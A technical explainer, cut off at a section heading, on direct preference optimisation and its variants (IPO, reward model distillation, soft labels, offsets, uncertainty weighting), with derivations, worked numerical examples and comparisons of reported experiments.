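# Uncertainty-weighted preference optimisation losses and the role of reference policies

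## How can a model learn from comparisons without reinforcement learning?

Preference optimisation fine-tunes a language model on comparisons. Each comparison, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a judge (a person or another model) has picked as the better. The better response is called *chosen* and the other *rejected*. Comparisons suit tasks such as giving advice or summarising a post, where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts preference fine-tuning among the three methods that make up today's post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The other two are supervised fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

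The classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a scoring model to the comparisons and then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to score highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced the reinforcement learning with DPO, a single loss function computed directly from the comparisons. Researchers have since built many variants. Some bring a learned score back into the loss, some weight each comparison by how trustworthy its label looks, and a few do both. Most of them, like DPO, use the change in the model's probabilities relative to a second model, the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues derived the loss from a reinforcement-learning problem, which is why it includes a reference policy.

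### Pairs, scores and doubtful labels

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The π stands for *policy*, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that chooses actions, which is also used for the language model being trained. Because a product of hundreds of probabilities is tiny, all the methods below use its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

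Training on comparisons usually starts from a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, which has already learned to imitate demonstrations of good answers, rather than from the raw text predictor. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports using about 13,000 prompts for the supervised stage and about 33,000 for the comparisons. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each comparison prompt, and a ranking of nine responses contains 36 preference pairs.

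To get from pairs to numbers, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one response to the other:

P(y₁ beats y₂ given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The logistic, or sigmoid, function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves in two lines that adding the same number of points to every response to a prompt changes no preference probability. Comparisons therefore can't determine the absolute level of a reward. The derivation of DPO relies on this property.

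An explicit reward model is a separate network that estimates r. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt an early OpenAI summarisation system from scratch and describe the usual construction in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They took the SFT model, added a linear layer that outputs one number, and used only that layer's output at the end-of-text token. Training is then ordinary logistic regression on score differences. It minimises −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the observed label.

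The formula is a convenient simplification, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists cases where its assumptions fail. It implies that preferences are transitive, but people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A because different qualities decide each comparison. It also assumes that everyone shares one reward function. When there are distinct groups of labellers with different preferences, binary comparisons do not contain enough information to recover the groups.

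Labels are noisy even where the formula fits reasonably well. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair had the same reward gap and labellers chose independently, that rate would mean each labeller picked the better response about 84% of the time, so roughly one label in six would favour the worse response. Real pairs vary in difficulty. In the summarisation data that Huang and colleagues used, labellers recorded their confidence on a nine-point scale running from one response to the other. The largest reward model matched the human choice on 79.5% and 76.5% of validation pairs at the two ends of the scale, but on only 58–59% at the ratings next to the middle.

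Statisticians call doubt of this kind *aleatoric* uncertainty. It comes from noise or ambiguity in the judgement itself, so collecting more pairs of the same sort does not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data would reduce it. The same dataset probably produces epistemic uncertainty too, because its training part compares responses from 47 distinct pairings of source models and its validation part from 241, so the reward model has to score kinds of text that were absent from its training data. The distinction matters for any scheme that weights pairs by trust, because a low-confidence score may mean a close call between two decent answers or a clear case unlike anything in the training data. Zhao adds that some disagreement reflects differences in raters' culture, expertise and context rather than noise, and that averaging their labels can erase the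 structure that matters most.

### The loop that DPO replaces

Given a reward model, the next step is to adjust the policy until its responses score well. Gradient descent cannot do this directly, because the score depends on sampled discrete tokens and sampling them is not differentiable. The standard solution is a policy gradient method, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses, scores them, and raises the probability of those that scored better than expected.

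In each round of training, the policy first samples responses, called rollouts. Huang and colleagues sampled a million of them in batches of 512, going through a set of 116,722 Reddit posts more than eight times. The reward model then gives each finished response a single score. It was trained to score only at the end-of-text token, so a response that hits the length limit without ending has no meaningful score, and they assign it a fixed −1.

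From the score the program subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model, which here takes the part of the reference policy. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖πref) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log(π(y|x)/πref(y|x))

The divergence is zero when the policy and the reference agree exactly, and positive otherwise. If the reference gives two responses even odds and the policy moves them to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37. The penalty is this divergence multiplied by a coefficient β. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it: the reward model is accurate only near the text it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) explains that code applies the penalty to each token separately. The reward model's score is applied only to the last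 token.

A summary of fifty tokens earns one score, though some of those tokens helped more than others. To assign credit to each token, PPO trains a second output, the value head, which predicts at each token the total reward still to come. The *advantage* is the difference between the actual outcome and this prediction, and it determines whether a token becomes more or less likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the value head as a small layer on top of the policy, often starting from the SFT model. Huang and colleagues instead used a separate network that starts from the reward model, and they remark that after training it behaves like a reward model for individual tokens.

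PPO divides a token's current probability by its probability when the response was sampled, and clips that ratio to a narrow range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2, beyond which further change brings no gain. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) gives pseudocode in which the optimiser makes several passes over the batch, using the sum of the policy and value losses, before new responses are sampled. Clipping limits the size of each update by comparing the policy with its own recent snapshot, while the KL penalty limits total drift by comparing it with the SFT model. Only the SFT model is a reference policy in the sense later used in DPO.

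Reinforcement learning takes a lot of memory and time, and it sometimes goes wrong. Huang and colleagues report that it requires three to four models in GPU memory at once, as well as time to generate text. Their best 6.9-billion-parameter policy wrote summaries that GPT-3.5 preferred to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. But two of their runs with a one-billion-parameter model drifted to KL divergences of about 50 and 85. Both did well on the training objective, with higher total reward than neighbouring runs even after the KL penalty. Yet their text had degenerated into long strings of words without spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred it less than 20% of the time.

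### From the penalised objective to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the same objective as the loop. For a given prompt, find the policy π that maximises the average, over responses drawn from π, of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/πref(y|x))

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation of the average of log(π(y|x)/πref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β. The reward term can move inside the logarithm, since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), and the expression becomes the logarithm of π(y|x) divided by πref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β). That denominator is almost a probability distribution over responses. It fails only in that its values do not sum to one, so one divides by their sum, Z(x), and gets

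π∗(y|x) = πref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π‖π∗) − log Z(x). Only the KL term depends on π, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π∗. So π∗ is the optimum, and proving this requires no sampling or gradients.

The best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 1, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to any other response by about 2.7. With β = 0.1, the same point multiplies them by about 22,000. A very large β leaves the reference almost unchanged, and a β near zero puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring response.

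Researchers knew this formula before DPO, and it had limited practical use because of Z(x), a sum over every response the model could possibly give. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^235 responses of fifty tokens. Rafailov and colleagues read the equation backwards instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π∗(y|x)/πref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The reward still contains the intractable term β log Z(x), but this term depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, which makes it invariant to constant shifts in reward, so β log Z(x) cancels.

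A few names make the result readable. The *policy margin* Δθ is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under the policy in training. The *reference margin* Δref is the same difference under the reference policy. The *relative margin* is Δθ − Δref. Put the trainable policy πθ in the place of π∗, and the reward gap between chosen and rejected is β times the relative margin. Placing that gap in the Bradley–Terry formula and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss for one pair:

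loss = −log σ(β(Δθ − Δref))

This loss has the same form as the loss for a reward model, but no separate network outputs the reward. The reward is instead calculated from the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to a response, as β log(πθ(y|x)/πref(y|x)). This is called the *implicit reward*, and because it depends on the policy, fitting it to the labels and improving the policy happen in the same step.

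Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference policy gives every response some probability, each family of rewards that differ only by a constant per prompt contains exactly one member of the form β log(π/πref), so restricting rewards to this form rules out none of these families. The proof assumes that the policy can take any distribution, which a finite network trained on finite data cannot. Raheja and Pochhi point to a further gap between theory and practice. PPO applies the KL penalty at every update, whereas DPO's constraint holds only at the optimum and is not enforced during training. They see this as one reason why DPO overfits more easily.

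### The gradient and a worked pair

The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), which gives the gradient of the loss for one pair:

gradient = −β · σ(−β(Δθ − Δref)) · [∇ log πθ(chosen|x) − ∇ log πθ(rejected|x)]

The bracket gives the direction of the update, so gradient descent raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The factor in front of it, σ(−β(Δθ − Δref)), is the probability that the implicit reward currently gives to the opposite of the label. It is close to 1 when the implicit reward strongly favours the rejected response and close to 0 when it strongly favours the chosen one. The reference policy's parameters are fixed during training, so it affects each pair's update only through this factor. Rafailov and colleagues found the factor necessary because a naive version without it could cause the language model to degenerate.

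Suppose β = 1 and the reference policy has Δref = −3, so it gives the rejected response e³, or about 20, times the probability of the chosen one. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference, so the relative margin is 0, the loss is 0.693 and the factor is 0.5. Once training has moved the policy to Δθ = −1, the relative margin is −1 − (−3) = 2. The implied probability of the observed label is then σ(2) = 0.881, the loss is −log 0.881 = 0.127 and the factor is σ(−2) = 0.119. The pair's weight in the gradient has fallen to less than a quarter of its original value, although the policy still gives the rejected response 2.7 times the probability of the chosen one.

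A β of 1 keeps the arithmetic simple but is high by the standards of practice. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. The same margins give quite different numbers there:

| β | β × relative margin | Implied probability of the label | Loss | Factor | β × factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.598 | 0.450 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 | 0.134 |
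| 1 | 2.0 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 0.119 |

With β = 0.1, the pair's factor has barely fallen, and the policy must move ten times as far from the reference to reach the same implied confidence.

Suppose many people had judged the two responses in the worked pair, and 88.1% of them had agreed with the label. At a policy margin of −1, the majority labels would push the margin up with weight 0.881 × 0.119, and the minority labels would push it down with the same weight, 0.119 × 0.881. That margin would be correct, since it is the optimum for a true reward gap of 2. Most datasets, however, hold only one label per pair, so there are no minority labels to push the margin down, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit.

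If the single label is instead a mistake, with chosen and rejected swapped, the relative margin becomes −2, the loss 2.127 and the factor 0.881. The wrong label's gradient is now weighted more than seven times as heavily as the right label's was. The built-in factor measures how far the policy disagrees with a label, but not whether the policy or the label needs correcting. As the policy improves, more of the remaining gradient comes from labels that are wrong or merely odd. A separate weight for the label's trustworthiness would supply the missing information.

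### What goes and what stays

DPO removes much of the reinforcement learning loop. Training involves no rollouts, per-sample scores, value head or advantages, so it also needs no clipping or snapshot of the recent policy. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) report that DPO keeps two models in memory instead of four. The loss function in the original paper takes a few lines of code.

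The method still needs labelled pairs, an SFT model to start from, and a chosen value for the coefficient β. The loss also still uses the reference policy's log-probabilities for both responses in each pair, which requires a forward pass through the reference for each response. If the reference and the dataset are fixed, a program can compute these log-probabilities once in advance and store them.

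The derivation makes the choice of reference model look more obvious than it is. In the ideal pipeline, the SFT model generates both responses, people label them, and the same SFT model becomes the reference. Many practitioners prefer to reuse a public dataset whose responses came from another model, which may not be available outside the company that built it. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first trained a model to imitate the chosen responses, then used it as the reference to get closer to the distribution behind the data.

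Early tests favoured DPO over PPO. On a task of writing positive film reviews, where a classifier supplied the true reward, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 rated DPO's output above the human-written reference 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. These models had at most six billion parameters, and the comparison depends on how well the researchers ran the PPO baseline. Huang and colleagues trained DPO and an explicit reward model on the same pairs in the same order, and found that DPO's implicit reward predicted held-out human choices less accurately at all three model sizes and across four random seeds. They suspect that the parameterisation is at least partly responsible, because a reward model can shift its score through one linear layer, while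 DPO has to change the log-probabilities of many tokens to produce the same shift. If they are right, the two rewards are equivalent in theory but not in practice, which is one reason to use an explicit reward model alongside DPO.

### Three meanings of "no reinforcement learning"

Papers in this field often call a method "RL-free", which can mean at least three things. The method may use no policy gradient and instead update the model with an ordinary supervised loss. It may use no rollouts, so the model never trains on its own fresh samples. Or it may have no explicit reward model. DPO fits all three descriptions, which is probably why people so often conflate them.

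Other methods remove only some parts of the reinforcement learning pipeline. Xiao and colleagues apply the label "RL-free" to methods that sample several responses from the policy, score them with a reward model and fine-tune on the best one. These methods use rollouts and a reward model but no policy gradient. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that RRHF, a ranking loss, also avoids reinforcement learning but still relies on a reward model to order the candidates. They also describe RLOO and GRPO, which drop PPO's value model. This reduces computation, but both are still policy-gradient methods. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards keeps the policy gradient and the rollouts, but a program that checks the answer can replace the learned reward model. In iterative DPO, which Raheja and Pochhi discuss, the current policy generates new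 pairs between rounds of DPO training, which reintroduces rollouts without changing the loss.

Preference ranking optimisation (PRO), which Liu and colleagues also cover, helps explain the losses that add a learned reward to DPO. PRO trains a model on a fixed list of responses that people have ranked, and uses a reward model only to decide how strongly to separate each pair.

| Method | Policy gradient | Rollouts | Explicit reward model |
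|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, RLOO, GRPO | yes | yes | yes |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | yes | yes | no, a checker can replace it |
| Fine-tuning on the best of several samples | no | yes | yes |
| Iterative DPO | no | yes, between rounds | optional, for labelling |
| PRO | no | no | yes |
| DPO | no | no | no |

The components in the three columns have different drawbacks. A policy gradient makes training unstable and, in PPO, requires maintaining a value model. Rollouts take time to generate, but without them training depends on whatever responses the dataset contains. An explicit reward model adds comparatively little computation on a fixed dataset, because it can score every response once, before training begins.

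In one sense, DPO is also still reinforcement learning. It optimises the same penalised reward as the PPO loop, and its original derivation treats a whole response as one action in a bandit problem, the simplest reinforcement learning setting. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and Park, 2024) derives the same loss in the token-by-token setting that PPO uses, as a form of inverse Q-learning, a method that infers rewards from preferred behaviour. On this account, DPO can assign some credit to individual tokens, even though its labels compare only whole responses.

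## How does a learned reward model enter the loss?

With one label per pair, the DPO loss has no minimum, because the label records which response won but not by how much. A learned reward model estimates the size of the preference, and researchers have used that estimate in the loss as a target for the margin, a soft label or an offset. Adding an offset is equivalent to changing the reference policy and, unlike using a target, leaves the loss without a minimum.

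### Why the margin has no limit

Suppose that 80% of people prefer response A to response B, but the dataset contains only one judgement, from someone who chose A. The best-fitting preference probability is then 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of 1 means an infinite reward gap, so the optimal policy never produces B, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) use this example in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* to show that the KL penalty weakens as labels approach unanimity. They also trained tiny policies over three possible responses, with one comparison for each pair and a consistent ranking. DPO put all the probability on the top response at every penalty strength they tried.

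Language-model preference data typically have one label per pair, and few responses occur in more than one pair. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyse an idealised version in which no response occurs twice and the policy has a free parameter for each response. The DPO loss then reaches its lowest value for any policy that gives the rejected responses zero probability and each chosen response a probability above zero, so an optimal policy can place almost all its probability on text that appears nowhere in the dataset. In a toy model that ignores word order, they also prove that DPO can shift probability from the chosen response to strings that repeat the one token that most distinguishes it from the rejected response. Real networks share parameters across responses, and training usually stops early, so they need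 not reach such a degenerate solution. In this analysis, β affects how fast training approaches that solution but does not prevent it.

A reward model trained on the same labels has the same infinite optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF avoids this because the reward model, which researchers usually regularise, never fits the labels completely. Its scores therefore stay finite, which keeps the policy near the reference. DPO lacks this safeguard because it trains no reward model.

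Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), needs no reward model either. In place of r, the penalised objective uses the probability that a response beats a random alternative, which cannot exceed 1. Up to a constant factor, the resulting loss for one pair is

loss = (Δθ − Δref − 1/(2β))²

Training now pulls the relative margin towards 1/(2β) from either side. If the reference gives two responses equal odds and everyone prefers the first, IPO's best policy produces it 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 0.1, whereas DPO's best policy always produces it. The worked pair has a relative margin of 2, above its target of 0.5, so the IPO gradient moves the policy margin from −1 down towards −2.5.

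Measured in implicit reward, IPO's target gap is one half for every pair, whether the preferred response is slightly better or much better. The fixed target also causes problems with rankings. Fisch and colleagues consider data that rank C above B and B above A. Adding a comparison that ranks C above A should, if anything, widen the gap between C and A, but under IPO the gap shrinks from twice the target to one and a third times the target. The original paper's evidence for IPO is also thin, since Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues ran experiments only on problems with three or four possible responses.

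### A separate target for each pair

Fisch and colleagues replace IPO's constant with a reward model's estimate for the pair at hand. Their loss is

loss = (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β × relative margin)²

This method is called reward model distillation, after the usual term for training one network to reproduce another's outputs. IPO is the special case in which every chosen response has reward 1 and every rejected response has reward 0, apart from a factor of two in β. If a reward model scores the chosen response of the worked pair one point above the rejected one, the implicit reward gap of 2 is too wide, and training moves the policy margin from −1 towards −2. Swapping the two responses leaves the loss unchanged, so the pairs need no preference labels once the reward model exists.

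The policy that minimises this loss is also optimal for the KL-penalised objective with reward r, which the PPO loop optimises. The proof does not need the Bradley–Terry assumption and allows any finite score as the reward, but it requires data that cover every prompt and every possible pair of responses. No dataset does, so in practice the loss does not directly constrain the policy on responses that the dataset omits. The reward model can be much larger than the policy.

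Distillation copies the reward model's errors along with everything else. Fisch and colleagues therefore also consider a family of plausible reward models and look for the policy with the best worst-case improvement over the reference across the family. They show that this policy is, among those that are optimal for some member, the closest to the reference in *forward* KL divergence, KL(πref‖π). Forward KL averages over the reference's responses instead of the policy's, so it becomes large when the policy withdraws probability from text that the reference would produce. The practical loss is

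(smallest distillation loss over the reward models in the family) + λ·KL(πref‖πθ)

Taking the smallest loss trains each batch on the reward model that the policy already matches best. This step looks optimistic, and the caution comes from the KL term. A small family of reward models may contain no good approximation to the true reward, but a very large one will have some member that penalises any change, which leaves the policy at the reference. Adding the same KL term to ordinary DPO gives *pessimistic DPO*, which has a finite optimum without an explicit reward model.

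To test these losses, Fisch and colleagues trained an "oracle" reward model on Reddit summary comparisons and relabelled every pair with it, so they could measure the true reward exactly. The oracle preferred a clearly longer summary in 61% of the examples. They drew training sets of 30,000 relabelled pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. At the low end, shorter summaries usually win, although the oracle does not favour them overall. All policies and reward models started from PaLM-2-XS, a Google language model.

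Every distilled version earned a higher oracle reward than DPO and IPO (p < 0.01) when the longer summary won half the time or less. The best results in that range generally came from a family of five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. Pessimistic DPO showed no advantage over the distilled versions, which suggests that the per-pair target matters more than the extra KL term.

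The design favoured the family of reward models, because the experimenters knew which bias they had planted and varied that bias across the members. A family made of checkpoints from one reward model's training run brought no gain. The oracle was itself a reward model, so its preferences were probably easier for learned reward models to recover than people's would have been. On data without a planted bias, the benefit almost disappeared. On Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, with a Gemini model as judge, the five-model version beat the SFT model 65.8% of the time, compared with 65.6% for single-model distillation and 64.2% for DPO. In direct comparisons with DPO, the five-model version won 49.7% and lost 46.9%, while single-model distillation won and lost equally often.

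*REBEL* (Gao, Chang et al., 2024) applies the same squared loss in repeated rounds. In each round of the main experiments, the current policy generates two responses to a prompt, the reward model scores both, and the policy from the start of the round serves as the reference. REBEL therefore needs rollouts, but no value head or clipping. If every round solved its regression exactly, it would multiply each response's probability by e^(r/β) and then normalise the probabilities. After T rounds the policy would be proportional to πref·exp(T·r/β), where πref is the initial model, so the pull towards that model weakens with each round.

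Two of their comparisons show what a reward gap adds to a hard label. On Reddit summaries, they ran iterative DPO with the same loop as REBEL, but converted each reward gap into a label for the winner. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred REBEL's summaries to human-written ones 70.2% of the time, against 63.1% for iterative DPO. At 1.4 billion parameters the figures were 55.1% and 47.2%. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO and with one round of REBEL on identical pairs, made from the best and worst of five responses. On the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, REBEL's win rate was 48.3% and DPO's was 44.9%. The scores were closer on the uncorrected version, at 41.8% and 41.6%, and on Arena-Hard, a harder set of prompts, at 34.5 and 34.0. The size of the gap seems to carry useful information, though how much depends heavily on the setting.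 Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that reward differences allow faster convergence than randomly drawn labels, and report further gains from fresh samples.

### Soft labels

A reward gap can also become a probability, p = σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), the share of people expected to agree with the label. The loss then counts the pair in both directions:

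loss = −p·log σ(z) − (1 − p)·log σ(−z), where z = β × relative margin

The derivative of this loss with respect to z is σ(z) − p. It is zero when the policy's implied probability equals p, which happens when the implicit reward gap equals the reward model's gap. The squared distillation loss has the same optimum, but its gradient grows in proportion to the error. The soft-label gradient with respect to z stays between −1 and 1, so a single extreme reward score distorts training less under the soft-label loss.

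Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, use a language-model judge to score chains of reasoning between 0 and 1. A chain with one arithmetic slip might get 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed chain 0.2. They treat the scores as Bradley–Terry rewards and prove that, at the optimum, implicit reward gaps equal score gaps. The score gap is at most 1, at which the higher-scoring chain is preferred 73% of the time, so the optimal relative margin never exceeds 1/β. The proof assumes that preferences follow these Bradley–Terry probabilities. If the higher-scoring chain is always labelled as chosen and the loss treats that label as certain, the optimal margin is again infinite.

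A soft label can act more like a weight on the margin than a finite target for it. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports that conservative DPO, which uses the two-sided loss above, performed poorly when most labels were only modestly confident. The paper replaces the chosen response's probability with π(chosen)^p · π(rejected)^(1−p), and the rejected response's with π(chosen)^(1−p) · π(rejected)^p, under both the policy and the reference. This multiplies the relative margin by 2p − 1, so a pair with p = 0.5 drops out and a pair with p = 1 gives ordinary DPO. For p between 0.5 and 1, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

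The losses differ even in the direction of their gradients. Suppose a reward model gives the worked pair a gap of 1, so p = 0.731, and the policy margin is now −1. The push below is the negative of the loss's derivative with respect to that margin.

| Loss | Push on the policy margin | Policy margin at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.119 | no minimum |
| IPO | −3.0 | −2.5 |
| Distillation | −2.0 | −2 |
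| Two-sided soft label | −0.150 | −2 |
| Geometric averaging | +0.131 | no minimum |

### Offsets

An offset is the smallest change to the DPO formula. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract a number from the scaled relative margin:

loss = −log σ(β(Δθ − Δref) − offset)

"Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset" derives its loss, ODPO, from a model of noisy judgement. The model adds independent Gumbel noise to the implicit reward of each response. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that the chosen response still has the higher reward, and the formula inside the ODPO loss gives the probability that its reward is higher by more than the offset. The offset is α times an increasing function of the difference between the two responses' scores, which can come from a reward model or from people.

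*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) expresses ODPO and SimPO, which has no reference policy, as a single loss with a subtracted margin. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) uses both a reward model's margin and the policy's implicit margin. TUR-DPO uses a shaped reward and also weights pairs by uncertainty.

A subtracted offset keeps the gradient strong for longer on pairs with a large quality gap. It does not cap the margin, because a wider margin still lowers the loss at any offset.

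In their main experiments, Amini and colleagues set the offset to the logarithm of the score difference, which is negative for differences below 1. Their scores for film reviews ran from 0 to 2, so a difference of 1.8 gave an offset of 0.59 and a difference of 0.5 gave −0.69. The loss subtracts the offset from the difference in implicit rewards, so for pairs with a negative offset the gradient begins to fade before the implicit rewards are in the right order.

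Experiments comparing ODPO with DPO varied β and measured the trade-off between reward and KL divergence. With 5,000 or 10,000 pairs of film reviews, ODPO produced every point on the Pareto frontier, and with 7,500 it produced 66% of them. In a detoxification test, DPO barely reduced toxicity with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while ODPO cut it by almost half. The advantage shrank at 10,000 pairs. On Reddit summaries, where the scores were human quality ratings, ODPO's win rates over DPO at five sampling temperatures were 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57%. With 100 test prompts, the standard error is about five percentage points, so only the 62% is distinguishable from an even split.

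### An offset is a change of reference policy

Suppose each response has a score o(x, y), and let Δo be the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. Adding Δo inside the loss gives

β(Δθ − Δref) + Δo = β(Δθ − (Δref − Δo/β))

The right-hand side is an ordinary DPO margin with a reference margin of Δref − Δo/β. A policy proportional to πref(y|x)·exp(−o(x, y)/β) has that margin, because the constant that makes its probabilities sum to 1 cancels between the two responses. Adding the offset is therefore the same as running DPO with a reference that gives less probability to high-scoring responses. Subtracting it makes the reference proportional to πref(y|x)·exp(o(x, y)/β), which gives them more.

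The identity requires the offset to be a difference between two scores, one for each response. The gap between a reward model's scores meets this condition, but a constant margin can fail it. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, the first two margins imply that the scores of A and C differ by twice the constant, while the third implies that they differ by the constant. Log-scaled gaps can fail in the same way. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) studies when known margins can be absorbed into rewards for individual responses, and uses the cases where they cannot. In those cases the margins fix the units of reward, so the comparison scores determine how noisy a prompt's judgements are separately from the reward gaps.

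*AlphaDPO* (2024) proves that DPO with a uniform reference policy becomes SimPO, up to a constant margin.

The identity also shows what a policy learns from a loss with a reward offset. Suppose labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with a true reward r*, and there are enough of them to reveal the preference probabilities. DPO's optimum is then the reference times exp(r*/β), rescaled. With an offset from a learned reward r, multiplied by a coefficient γ, the optimum is proportional to

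πref·exp((r* − γr)/β) if the offset is added, and πref·exp((r* + γr)/β) if it is subtracted.

With a perfect reward model and γ = 1, adding the offset cancels the labels and the policy stays at the reference. Subtracting it doubles the reward, which has the same effect as halving β. Amini and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied α, as larger values tended to bring higher reward and more divergence from the SFT model. Their frontier comparisons allow for this by varying β, but the summarisation test used β = 0.5 for both methods, so some of ODPO's advantage there might come from an effectively weaker penalty.

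An added offset suits a quality that the policy should learn to ignore or avoid. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) starts from a reinforcement-learning objective that subtracts α from the reward for each token, and derives a loss that adds α times the difference in length to the scaled margin. The policy then learns the true reward minus α times length, as the identity implies. Adding a measure of a desired quality in the same place, with the aim of reinforcing it, makes the policy learn less of that quality.

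On the worked pair, an offset of 1 has these effects:

| Offset | Value inside σ | Loss | Gradient factor | Equivalent Δref | Optimal Δθ for a true reward gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | −3 | −1 |
| 1, added | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 | −4 | −2 |
| 1, subtracted | 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 | −2 | 0 |

Adding the offset lowers the loss by more than half even though the policy is the same, so loss curves with and without an offset are not comparable. It also lowers the gradient factor to 0.047, so training shifts to other pairs sooner. Subtracting the offset raises the factor to 0.269.

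Whether the reward model's gap is added or subtracted matters most when a label is wrong. If chosen and rejected are swapped, the gap changes sign too. The gradient factor, 0.881 without an offset, rises to 0.953 when the gap is added and falls to 0.731 when it is subtracted. The mistaken label's factor is then about 20 times what the correct label's would be with addition and 2.7 times with subtraction, compared with 7.4 times in ordinary DPO. Subtracting the gap therefore gives some protection against labels that the reward model contradicts. An offset based on the annotator's stated strength of preference does not, because it stays positive when the annotator is wrong. Subtracting an offset of 1 in that case raises the factor to 0.953.

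## What does an uncertainty weight change?

A reward gap measures how much better the chosen response is, but not how reliable the label is. Researchers have accounted for label uncertainty in DPO in four ways. They multiply a pair's loss by a weight, adjust the label for a known error rate, subtract an uncertainty penalty from the reward, or divide the margin by a noise scale. The weight leaves the pair's own optimum unchanged, while the other three methods move it and can each enlarge the update on an uncertain pair.

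The table applies them to the worked pair. The product of β and the relative margin is z, which equals 2 for this pair, and the gradient factor is the size of the loss's gradient with respect to z. The last column is for a hypothetical case in which many people judged the pair and 88.1% favoured the chosen response, as a reward gap of 2 predicts.

| Operation | Loss for one pair | Factor, correct label | Factor, swapped label | Optimal z |
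|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | −log σ(z) | 0.119 | 0.881 | 2 |
| Weight, w = 0.6 | −w·log σ(z) | 0.072 | 0.528 | 2 |
| Flip rate ε = 0.1, cDPO | −(1 − ε)·log σ(z) − ε·log σ(−z) | 0.019 | 0.781 | 1.42 |
| Flip rate ε = 0.1, rDPO | (−(1 − ε)·log σ(z) + ε·log σ(−z)) / (1 − 2ε) | 0.244 | 1.006 | 3.71 |
| Penalty difference Δu = 0.5 | −log σ(z + Δu) | 0.076 | 0.924 | 1.5 |
| Noise scale, q = 2 | −log σ(z/q) | 0.134 | 0.366 | 4 |

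### Multiplying the loss by a weight

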